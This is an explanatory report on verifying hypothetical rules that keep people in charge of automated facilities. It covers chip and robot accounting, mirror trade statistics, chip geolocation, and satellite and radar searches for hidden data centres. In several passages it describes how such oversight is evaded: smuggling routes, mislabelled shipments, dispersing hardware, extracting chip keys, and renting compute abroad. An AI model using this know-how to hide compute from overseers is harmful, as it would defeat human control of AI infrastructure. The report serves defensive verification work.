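# Finding Undeclared Automated Facilities by Remote Sensing and Challenge Inspection

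## What counts as an undeclared automated facility, and why it has to be searched for

An undeclared automated facility is an industrial site that runs with few or no people in it and that its owner has left off a required declaration. That requirement is hypothetical, because no treaty or law obliges states or firms to declare their large data centres, robot factories, chip plants and power stations to a verifying body and to keep people in charge of them. Nobody has therefore searched for undeclared ones yet. Most of what can be said about automated facilities in general is by analogy with decades of searches for hidden weapons sites, especially nuclear ones, and with a small recent literature on how states could check limits on AI computing.

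A *declaration* is the list of facilities and activities that a state or firm gives to the verifying body. An *undeclared facility* is a site that the rules require on that list but that is missing from it. The nearest legal model comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep their civil nuclear material out of weapons. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) counts as undeclared any nuclear facility that a state had a duty to notify and did not, including plants that are under construction or closed down. Whether a site is undeclared therefore depends on when the duty begins. Until the agency's board approved a change in 1992, a state owed preliminary design information on a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material went in. Under the modified rule, the state owes it as soon as it decides to build. A half-finished building that a state could lawfully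 keep secret under the old rule could therefore violate the new one. Whoever writes a rule for data centres will also have to choose when the duty to declare begins.

An *automated facility* is a site whose main work runs with few or no people present. This is a matter of degree, and today's big AI sites do not fully qualify because they need a lot of hands-on maintenance during training runs, which *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) identifies as the main obstacle to putting such a site under the sea. A rule would need to specify how many people can be present and at which hours. It would also need to test whether those people have authority over the work, since the only people in the building might be a guard and a cleaner.

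A *signature* is an observable trace that a type of facility leaves, such as cooling equipment, waste heat or a power line. States look for signatures partly with *national technical means*, their own satellites and other sensors, which let one state check another without entering it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) extends "national technical means" to almost anything a state can do without the suspect's help, including using customs data, financial records and rewards for whistleblowers. The narrower sense is more useful for a search, since sensors and informants fail in different ways.

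### Four kinds of facility

Data centres have received nearly all the attention so far. Researchers measure their computing capacity in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia AI chip. According to figures collected in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts around the clock and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, while a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. The case for human staff is that somebody should be able to switch the machines off. The paper treats complete shutdown as the last resort that stays reliable when every other form of monitoring leaves doubt.

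Chip plants are far larger and far fewer. Only a handful make advanced AI chips, and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes almost all the advanced logic chips. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could build a secret plant for such chips today, given its size and complexity. A rule might put people in these plants because their output limits how much computing anyone can have.

Robot factories are harder to define and identify. They range from a workshop to a hall of many thousands of square metres, and from outside they look much like other light industry. Proposals for AI agreements concentrate on chips and don't address these factories. A staffing rule would respond to the worry that robots in a factory could build more robots, so that production could grow without any person agreeing to it.

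Power stations range from a few megawatts to several thousand, and the big ones are hard to mistake for anything else. On this view, people should be in the control room because whoever runs the station can cut off power to the data centre or factory it supplies. American regulators already require licensed operators in the control rooms of nuclear power stations, though for reactor safety.

### A site nobody knows about, and a known site without its people

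An owner can break such a rule by running a site that is missing from the declaration, or by declaring a site, promising to staff it, and then letting its machines run without staff. The second is a staffing breach. Wasil and colleagues make the same distinction for AI agreements, between unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs inside known data centres.

Finding an undeclared facility takes different evidence from detecting a staffing breach at a declared one. The verifying body doesn't know where an undeclared facility is, so useful evidence points to a location, such as a shipment of equipment with no declared destination, a new building with too much cooling for its size, or a power line that serves no known site. With a staffing breach, inspectors already have the address and probably a right to visit. They need to learn how the site runs from day to day, which takes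 shift records, interviews, and some indication of whether the people on the payroll make any decisions.

National technical means are much better suited to finding places. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) expect that a state can learn the broad shape of another's activity without its cooperation, including what it has invested in computing and power. They consider the same methods of limited use for learning what the computers are doing, because other states have no reliable access to that information. Whether the night shift turned up seems to fall somewhere in between, since an outside observer can see cars and lit windows but not who has authority there.

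Nuclear inspectors have long worked with a similar distinction. The IAEA's objectives in most states include detecting undeclared production at declared facilities and detecting undeclared material or activities in the state as a whole. The glossary's example of the first is an operator who secretly irradiates uranium targets in a declared, inspected reactor to make plutonium.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the most careful version of this division for AI computing in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, starting from an IAEA framework. They consider computing on the scale of thousands of high-end chips running for months, and they divide verification into two tasks. The first is to establish that declared uses comply with the rules, by checking that each use was what the owner claimed and had the required properties. The second is to establish that there are no undeclared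 uses, which means no unreported use of known data centres and no hidden data centres or hidden collections of chips. If all of these conditions hold, no large-scale use broke the rules.

The scheme carries over fairly well when people take the place of computations, but it also exposes an awkward intermediate case. Baker and colleagues note that a known data centre can contain a hidden cluster of chips, and an owner might similarly declare a campus but leave out one hall. The hall is legally an undeclared facility, but an inspector already at the campus is much more likely to find it than a satellite is.

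Under these definitions, an undeclared facility violates the rules even if it is full of workers, because the violation is the failure to declare it. Searchers will also rarely know whether people work at a site before they find it. They therefore have to look for undeclared sites of the relevant kinds, and determine whether each one is automated after finding it.

Baker and colleagues also argue that effort should go where the chance of detection is lowest. Let *p* be the chance of catching a staffing breach at a declared site, and *q* the chance of finding an undeclared facility. An owner who mainly wants to avoid detection will take the easier route, so the regime catches that owner with a probability of about min(*p*, *q*). If *p* is 95% and *q* is 20% (invented figures), the regime catches the owner about 20% of the time, and raising *p* to 99% with more inspectors does not change that.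 Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is approximate. Violators may spread small offences over both routes, or accept a riskier route because it is cheaper, and building a secret plant costs far more than running a declared one without its night shift. Still, a regime that only visits declared sites has a *q* close to zero.

### Correct and complete

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if nothing is missing. Inspectors can check correctness by visiting each listed site, counting the machines, meeting the staff, and comparing what they find with what the owner wrote. With enough access and time, they can check every entry.

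The same method cannot prove that a declaration is complete, however many visits find nothing wrong. Inspectors choose their visits from the list of declared sites, so a site left off the list has no chance of being chosen. A perfect record at the declared sites is what one would expect both from an honest owner and from one who hides the forbidden work elsewhere. Finding one hidden site, however, is enough to prove the declaration incomplete.

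Visits to declared sites can still produce clues. For example, a chip plant's records might show that it shipped more chips than all the declared data centres contain. Inspectors would then know that chips were missing, but they can seldom tell from such a clue where to look, so they have to search for the site.

The IAEA's agreements with most states had always covered all nuclear material in peaceful use, declared or not, but in practice its inspectors concentrated on declared material at declared plants. Undeclared material and activities were then discovered in several of these states. The best-known case was Iraq, where inspectors had missed a weapons programme. The IAEA says it began a reform called Programme 93+2 in 1993 to verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. The reform led in 1997 to a model for an additional protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors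 more information and access to more places. In 1999 the agency stated for the first time that all nuclear material in one state remained in peaceful activities. It draws this "broader conclusion" only when it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country.

A quarter of a century later, the gap between the two kinds of assurance is still wide. According to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency reached the broader conclusion that year for 75 states. For another 92, its conclusion covered only declared material. Of these, 61 had the additional protocol in force, and the agency was still evaluating whether they had anything undeclared. The other 31 had no such protocol. The figures show that establishing that a declaration is complete takes much longer than verifying what it lists, even for an agency with its own inspectors,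 a legal mandate and decades of practice. They do not mean that any of the 92 states is hiding something.

Technical analysis alone also cannot determine how much searching is enough. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Daley recalls the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Both figures were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, not results from seismology. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests. Daley expects the same dispute over AI and concludes that the realistic aim is to detect serious cheating early enough to respond to it. That seems the right standard for automated facilities too, since nobody will certify that a large country contains no undeclared robot factory.

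### The nearest proposals, and the politics of 2026

The closest thing to a full design is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition under American and Chinese leadership that would ban the largest training runs and bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside monitored facilities. The coalition would locate existing chips through intelligence work, power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of any location at another state's request. Scher and colleagues say the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

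Koopmanschap and Barten compared this draft with seven other proposals. All eight contain measures for monitoring facilities inside the regime, but two contain none for finding facilities outside it. They conclude that the detection of hidden capacity has had too little attention, and write that a regime without such detection monitors "only the compute that actors choose to show."

These proposals concern chips and what the chips compute. They would put inspectors into data centres but would not require people to take part in a data centre's own work. A staffing rule for factories and power stations goes well beyond these proposals. Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but probably could after about five years of serious effort.

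Governments in 2026 have moved towards the principle of human control over AI but have not addressed facilities. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails, including that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, and that independent experts can check how developers manage the risks. Britain wants to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency in 2027. The guardrails do not include a list of sites or a right to search for unlisted ones.

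In September, the United States and China agreed to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, after the two presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary announced that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Twenty nations, including Germany and Canada, called in September for a global body to oversee AI, but the United States abstained (Hallas 2026, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*). The US Congress is considering three serious bills on frontier AI, all of which would have a new regulator evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones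 (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). These bills regulate models, which are not tied to a fixed location.

If states agreed on a rule for facilities, the verifying body would probably start with equipment, because makers and customs offices keep records of chips and robots, and a shortfall at the declared sites is the earliest hint that other sites exist. It would then search satellite images for places where the missing machines could be, and measure the heat and electricity use of the likeliest ones. It can't ask whether people work in a building until it has identified a particular one. Permits, company records and insiders may then confirm the suspicion or supply an innocent explanation. Before any inspection, somebody has to judge whether the evidence justifies a request to enter, since a wrong accusation does harm of its own.

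## Tracing chips, robots and other equipment to see what is missing

*Equipment accounting* compares the equipment a country has made or imported with the equipment inspectors find at its declared sites. If the two differ by more than counting errors can explain, some of the machines are somewhere else. The verifying body picks a starting date and a list of controlled items, such as AI chips above a certain speed, and does this sum for each item:

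unexplained remainder = opening stock + production + imports − exports − scrap − items found at declared sites

Opening stock is what the country already held on the starting date. Manufacturers supply the production figures, customs offices supply the import and export figures, and owners or recyclers report what was scrapped. Only the last term comes from the body's own inspectors. Nuclear inspectors do much the same calculation for uranium and plutonium, and call the result "material unaccounted for".

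### When a remainder means something

In an invented case, an agreement covers a new type of chip from its first day of production, in every country that makes or uses it, so there is no opening stock and no trade with outsiders. No chips have been scrapped yet. The makers report 1,000,000 chips and inspectors locate 930,000, leaving 70,000 unaccounted for.

The makers' count of 1,000,000 chips and the inspectors' count of 930,000 may each be wrong by 3%, which is 30,000 and 27,900 chips. If neither error can be larger than that, together they account for at most 57,900 of the 70,000 missing chips, and at least 12,100 must be outside the declared sites. If the inspectors had located 945,000 chips, the 55,000 missing would have been within the 58,350 margin of error, and the counts could not have shown whether any chips were outside the declared sites.

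Often, though, 3% describes a typical error and not a ceiling. Independent errors partly cancel, so statisticians add their squares and take the square root, which gives √(30,000² + 27,900²), or about 41,000 chips. The remainder of 70,000 is 1.7 times that. If the errors follow a bell curve, an honest country would show a remainder at least that large about 4% of the time. A body that checked fifty honest countries a year and acted on remainders of this size would expect roughly two false alarms. If it acted only above twice the combined error, or 82,000 chips, it would not act on this remainder. An agreement would therefore have to specify whether "3 percent error" means a maximum or a typical error, because 70,000 missing chips would prove a violation under the first definition but be a borderline result under the second.

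The same percentage error also covers more chips as the stock grows. A site with 10,000 chips would go undetected in this example, and the real stock is far larger than the example's. In April 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that estimates who owns the world's AI chips, corrected a mistake in how it subtracted Oracle's holdings. The mistake had added around 1 million H100-equivalents, which is about 5% of the world total and equal to a hundred sites with 10,000 H100s each.

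Chips are easier to account for than plutonium, which sticks to pipes and which inspectors have to weigh and sample. Each chip is a separate object that can carry a unique number. If makers hand over lists of these numbers, inspectors can match chips to them one by one, with only clerical errors. They can also see which chips are missing and who bought them. Inspectors don't need to check every number. If 1% of the chips on a list are missing, a random check of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05.

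Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing in South-East Asia, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* The difference of about 50,000 was 37% of the reported imports, far too large to be a plausible miscount. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more Megaspeed warehouses, but gave no figure. Megaspeed denies smuggling. By mid-November 2026, Malaysia was investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary's imports had since left the country, Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported.

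A margin of error covers miscounting at the places an auditor visits, but not equipment in places the auditor left out, such as uninstalled servers in a warehouse. If many chips are unaccounted for, the auditor should therefore question the owner before suspecting a hidden site. A company that sells the chips is a poor choice to audit its own customer.

### Comparing two countries' trade records

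A dishonest importer will try to keep foreign purchases out of the sum, but a shipment between two countries should leave a record at each end. An analyst using *mirror trade statistics* compares one country's recorded exports of a product to a partner with the partner's recorded imports, and looks for a gap. Small gaps are normal because import values usually include freight and insurance while export values don't, goods shipped in December can arrive in January, and two customs offices may classify the same machine differently.

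Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records of trade in servers, the machines that hold AI chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Freight costs cannot explain a sixfold difference. Routing might explain part of it, since an exporter who ships through Hong Kong may name Hong Kong as the destination while Chinese customs officers name Malaysia as the origin. Such figures can be consistent with smuggling, but they are unlikely to prove it.

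The gap was visible because only one side had much reason to hide the trade. American rules forbid the sales, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out that selling the chips inside China is legal. Importers there could therefore declare them. If an agreement also bound the importing country, both sides might leave the trade out of their records, and comparing those records would reveal no gap.

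False descriptions also distort trade records. In October 2026 Malaysia announced that it had intercepted servers worth $12.2 million that the shippers had declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The servers were being shipped from one Asian country to another and would have been counted as trade in some other product if they had gone through. Permits help because they create a record that customs officers can compare with the cargo. Malaysia has required them for American AI chips since 2025. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* reports that on 16 November 2026 the United States issued rules requiring licences for semiconductor shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

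Analysts can use national totals to learn that a lot of equipment is missing, but they need records of individual shipments, which may name a buyer, to find a few companies worth investigating. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, used such records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, well under 1% of the gap that Juniewicz found on the Malaysian route alone. C4ADS considers its total almost certainly too low because it counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly. A company's name is only a lead, but it is a stronger one when other evidence points to the same place.

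### Few chip makers, many robot makers

The production term is easier to check when there are few makers, and AI chips are close to the best case. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones, by a 2024 count, and those plants depend on even fewer suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. Only a few firms make high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor. A verifying body could check reported chip production against the memory makers' sales. If each chip needs eight stacks and the memory makers sold eight million, a chip maker that reported 800,000 chips would have to account for the other 1.6 million stacks.

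The buyers are concentrated too. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The United States has received 72% of the capacity added since 2022, and China about 10%. If those five companies disclosed their holdings, a register would cover most of the world's AI chips within weeks. But new chips ship quickly. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, Google's AI chips, in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI estimates their computing power at 2 million H100-equivalents, twice that of the previous quarter's shipments. A register that ran three months late would miss all of these chips.

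Industrial robots are much harder to trace. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, of which 354,000 went to China, the largest market. Chinese makers supplied 55% of the robots installed there, and these left no customs record because they never crossed a border. The makers include older firms such as Estun and Siasun and many start-ups. Customs records would have covered most of the supply a decade ago, when China imported nearly three quarters of its robots (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?*).

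The stock of 5 million robots is also an estimate. The federation does not count scrapped machines but assumes that a robot leaves service after twelve years, so a fifteen-year-old robot still in use is missing from the total. The total could also be too high. Grant-Chapman and colleagues warn that Chinese firms have an incentive to exaggerate their robot purchases to collect subsidies, and that start-ups may inflate their sales. An inspector looking for robots that never existed would find a shortfall and might wrongly suspect a hidden factory.

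Precision gears offer a partial way to track robot arms. Each joint of an arm needs a compact gear that turns a motor's fast rotation into slow, exact movement, and a typical arm has six joints. Two Japanese companies, Nabtesco and Harmonic Drive Systems, long supplied most of these gears, so their sales gave a rough independent estimate of how many arms robot makers could build. The method has become less reliable as Chinese firms have started making the gears. The sales figures also include gears used in machine tools and repairs.

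Even a good count of robots would find only very large diversions. The Chang'an car factory in Chongqing, which opened in 2024 as Asia's largest "dark factory", finishes a car every minute with just over 2,000 robots and automated vehicles, equal to about 0.04% of the world's robots. Equipment accounting therefore seems unlikely to be more than a supporting method for robot factories, though it could be one of the main methods for AI chips.

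### Tracking chips in preference to hunting for buildings

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that verifiers should rely mainly on tracking chips and less on detecting secret data centres. Spreading hardware over many small sites makes it harder to find by imagery, which makes tracking more valuable. The paper adds that chips are closer than data centres to what an AI agreement would regulate. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, some of which run classified government networks. In 2024 more than 80% of data-centre electricity went to work other than AI, so an inspector with access to every site would mostly see irrelevant machines. The paper also argues that the supply chain is narrow enough that monitoring fewer than 20 plants would cover every new chip.

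They still recommend both methods, and think a search for buildings may work if the only sites that matter are those with more than about 50,000 AI chips. Their preference for tracing chips also suits a staffing rule less than it suits an AI agreement, because a staffing rule is about the building and who runs it. But a data centre needs chips to operate, so a list of missing chips is still a good place to start.

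The simplest form of tracking needs no new technology. Owners register their chips and the sites that hold them, report every sale, and admit inspectors who check a random sample. Cameras and guarded exits help keep the chips at their registered sites. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that governments could set up such a registry in under a year. The obstacle is political, since the scheme puts foreign inspectors inside data centres.

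A chip could also report its own location. A server at a known place sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored on it, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. Using several servers in different places narrows the location, usually to a region rather than a building.

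The method fails if someone extracts the chip's key, because another device can then answer in the chip's place. Some chips, including the H100, already have such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would withstand an attack by a capable state, and they expected new chips with better protection to take at least two years. The method also works only while the chip is online. If a chip stops responding, it may have broken, gone into storage or moved to an undeclared site, and someone has to visit its last known address to find out which.

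### What the account misses

Millions of AI chips were already in use before anyone proposed to register them. They are the opening stock, and any error in counting them carries into the whole calculation. Scher and colleagues would combine mandatory reporting with supply-chain records to find these chips. Their share of total computing power should shrink as new chips are added. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and if the total grew at that pace, chips from before the agreement would make up 40% of it after one year and 16% after two. An agreement that slowed production would also slow this decline. Old chips also become more useful as methods improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that, each year, developers have needed about a third as much computing as the year before to train a model of given ability.

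If a country makes its own chips, the tally must include domestic production, which outsiders cannot check at a border. For AI chips, this unchecked production is still small. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory. Analysts reached this estimate without access to Huawei's production records, which shows how useful it is to track a scarce part. The memory shortage will ease as Chinese memory makers expand towards 2030.

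Smuggling is the best-studied way chips go missing, but estimates of its scale vary widely. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. It called the data patchy and probably unreliable. For 2024, it estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000.

Epoch AI estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It used two methods. The first started from the nearly 300,000 that indictments and press reports alleged were diverted, and scaled this up by assuming that about a quarter of all diversion comes to light. The second multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by a guess at what each one sells. The results, 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close, but both methods use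 some of the same cases. The estimate depends most on the detection rate, which rests partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis put the total higher, at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted hardware, perhaps 1.5 million chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*. Some of the increase may reflect another year of smuggling.

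Epoch AI's middle estimate is about 3% of the world's stock, equal to the error on each count in the invented example. An accountant with only world totals could easily have missed all of it. Investigators found it through particular companies, dealers and court cases, so a verifying body would want accounts for each large buyer as well as for each country.

Once a chip is resold, the maker's list of buyers no longer shows who has it. In 2024, reporters found more than 70 dealers in China, many of whom sold a few dozen chips a month. A register can track a sale only if someone reports it, but sellers can ask beforehand whether the buyer could use the goods. A Bangkok company reportedly received servers worth about $2.5 billion, which would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. Grunewald sees the same pattern in most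 of the alleged cases, with a little-known company ordering far more chips than it has a clear use for.

Rental does not show up in the account, because every chip can be at its registered location while someone in another country decides what it does. Megaspeed, for example, rented chips in South-East Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which is generally legal.

### How nuclear inspectors use procurement data

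The nuclear field has tried formally comparing suppliers' reports with the buyer's. In March 1996, UN Security Council resolution 1051 set up a system to monitor exports to Iraq of listed goods with both civil and military uses. Supplier governments had to report the sales, and Iraq had to report the same purchases. A joint unit of the UN's weapons inspectors and the IAEA compared the two, and inspectors in Iraq could then visit plants to check whether the equipment was there. The system depended on at least one side reporting honestly, and Iraq had bought much of the equipment for its earlier weapons programme in secret.

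The additional protocol of 1997 extends a milder form of this to every state that accepts it. Governments report their exports of specified nuclear equipment every quarter, including where the buyer intends to use it, and importing states confirm the details if the IAEA asks. The intended place of use is the most valuable entry for finding undeclared sites, and ordinary customs data rarely include it.

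Abdul Qadeer Khan's network showed how much this kind of reporting could miss. In the 1970s Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch company that helped develop centrifuges for enriching uranium, and he took designs and supplier contacts back to Pakistan. The network he later ran sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. It ordered parts from workshops in several countries and shipped many of them through Dubai, so no single export record described a centrifuge plant. A Malaysian factory made thousands of components for Libya, and the company said it had thought they were oil and gas equipment.

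American and British intelligence services had been watching the network for years. In October 2003 they had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to an Italian port, where officials removed containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. They missed one, which arrived in March 2004. Libya had given up its programme by then and reported the container. Inspectors could again account for equipment, by comparing what the network had sold with what Libya handed over, but only after informants and Libya's change of policy had exposed the trade.

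The IAEA set up a unit in 2004 to study covert nuclear trade. It collects reports from companies about suspicious enquiries, including orders they refused. An enquiry shows that somebody wanted the part, and sometimes where they wanted it sent, even if no sale took place and customs offices have no record. Makers of chips, robot gears and large cooling units could report refused orders in the same way, perhaps months before the buyer had finished the building meant to house them.

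## Finding candidate sites in satellite images

A shortfall in the equipment accounts seldom reveals where the missing equipment is, and satellites are the only practical way to search all of a large country. Analysts start with free, low-resolution images of the whole country, pick out places where someone has cleared land or built a large hall, and buy high-resolution images of only those places.

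The *resolution* of an image is the width of ground that one pixel covers. At 10 metres, a square kilometre is 10,000 pixels, and a building of 2,000 square metres, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, is 20 of them. At 30 centimetres, the same square kilometre is about 11 million pixels, and an analyst can count the fans on a cooling unit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the price of commercial images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Covering a country the size of China once with sharp images would therefore cost at least $140 million, and new construction would start before anyone had finished examining them.

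| Images | Resolution | New image of the same place | What an analyst can make out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat (free) | 30 m | about every 8 days | large clearings |
| Sentinel-2 (free) | 10 m | about every 5 days | cleared land, outlines of large halls, new roofs |
| Sentinel-1 radar (free) | about 20 m | every 6 to 12 days | new structures, at night and through cloud |
| Daily commercial images | 3 to 4 m | daily | roads, single buildings, stages of construction |
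| Sharp commercial images | 30 to 50 cm | on order | generators, substations, cooling units, vehicles |
| Sharp commercial radar | 25 cm to 1 m | on order | shapes of buildings and large equipment, at night and through cloud |

### A search in two stages

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, paid for software to search for heavy construction anywhere in the world. *GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images* (Crall, Greenwell and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the resulting systems, which works in the same order as a human analyst would.

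The software first reduces several years of images at 10-metre resolution to one typical picture per sensor per year, which removes most clouds. A model then scores every pixel for signs of construction. The software outlines each group of high-scoring pixels and discards outlines smaller than 7,200 square metres or larger than 8 square kilometres. It would therefore discard a 2,000-square-metre building unless the builders had also disturbed at least 5,200 square metres around it. A smaller minimum size would keep such sites, but probably also a great many house plots and car parks.

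The software then examines images of each remaining place at 2-metre resolution. It labels the place at each date as site preparation, active construction or neither, and rejects places where it finds no construction. The earliest site preparation label gives the start date, and the last active construction label gives the end date.

An owner breaks the rule only once the duty to declare has begun, so analysts use archived images to work out when a site was built. Pabian (2015), in *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology*, a report for the European Commission's research centre, uses the term *negation date* for the date of the last image in which a building known to exist later is still missing. Construction must have begun between that image and the first one that shows the building. Pabian reports that public images with a resolution of only 80 to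 250 metres were enough to date the start of work on Syria's reactor at Al Kibar to about late July 2001, and that no other public source could do so. Those images were too coarse for anyone to recognise a reactor, but an analyst who already knew where to look could see when the ground changed.

Archives of sharp images have more gaps. According to Tearline's *Tracking the Industrial Growth of Modern China with High-Resolution Panchromatic Imagery*, many industrial sites in China appear in a sharp, cloud-free image about once a year or more over 15 years, and a few appear as often as daily. Satellite companies photograph a site far more often when a customer asks them to watch it. *Smartflow* (2025) notes that one company, BlackSky, can photograph a site up to 15 times between dawn and dusk. The same paper describes archives of many petabytes, too much for people to examine in full, so the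 first stage of a national search has to be largely automatic.

### What radar adds

The optical satellites in these examples record reflected sunlight, so they can't photograph a building site at night or under cloud. China put most of its second generation of nuclear weapons plants in or around the Sichuan basin, where low cloud usually hides the ground.

A radar satellite sends out microwave pulses and records the echoes, so it can make images in the dark and through most cloud. *Synthetic aperture radar* combines the echoes the satellite records along its path, so that a small antenna gives as much detail as a very long one would. Smooth ground and water reflect most of each pulse away from the satellite. Metal equipment sends much more of it back, and so do walls, because a wall forms a corner with the ground in front of it. A new building therefore makes the echo from its site stronger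 than it was before.

*GRASP EARTH* (2022) shows that the average radar echo from the site of Tokyo's Olympic village rose between September 2016 and March 2017, which dates the start of construction to those months without photographs. *Detecting the Presence of Vehicles and Equipment in SAR Imagery* (2020) uses the texture of free Sentinel-1 images to distinguish two levels of activity at construction-like sites. The locations were known beforehand, so the study tested the method for monitoring sites rather than finding them.

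Commercial radar satellites can match the detail of the best optical ones, but at that setting each image covers an area only 5 to 10 kilometres across, according to a table in the German Federal Foreign Office's *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* (2021). This makes them as unsuited to searching a whole country as sharp optical cameras. Radar images also take special training to read. Combining coarse radar and coarse optical images may be more useful for a first search. An AI model called Tessera does this, condensing a year of both kinds of image into a short numerical description of each place on Earth, for every year from 2017 to 2025, according to ESA's *Tessera AI model offers accessible way to view Earth*. An analyst can then search for places whose descriptions are similar to that of a known site.

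### How Epoch AI finds data centres

Epoch AI, which runs the largest public search for AI data centres, gets its leads from company announcements, news reports, commercial databases and social media posts, according to its *Methodology*. Its researchers then use images to find the exact location. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned the county in Google Earth, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and found buildings there that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They found some sites by accident. While looking for a Meta data centre in New Albany, Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park.

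To tell a data centre from a warehouse or a factory, the researchers look for three features together:

- **Cooling equipment.** AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling units usually stand outside, around the building or on its roof. They look like rectangular boxes with fans on top. Researchers also use them to estimate a site's power.
- **Backup generators.** These are usually diesel engines in long, plain boxes, which stand in a row beside the hall. They have no fans, and sharp images may show their exhaust stacks.
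- **A substation.** In the United States this is usually an open grey yard full of transformers and metal frames. In China and some hot countries it is often inside a building, and the cables may be the only clue.

A large hall surrounded by many backup generators and substations is much rarer than a hospital with backup generators or a factory with a substation. The Federation of American Scientists says an analyst needs images with a resolution of 50 centimetres or better to identify the main features of a data centre, and better than 30 centimetres to make out the small fans on air-cooled units.

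Amazon's standard data centre design has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely. A site's power supply can also be some distance away. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that xAI put gas turbines for Colossus 2, its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, across the state border in Mississippi.

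Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the AI computing delivered worldwide. By December 2026 the hub covered 99 sites, with enough power for 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. Epoch AI estimated that these sites held 46% of deployed AI computing capacity on 3 December, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. It compared the capacity at the sites with the total in its database of chip sales.

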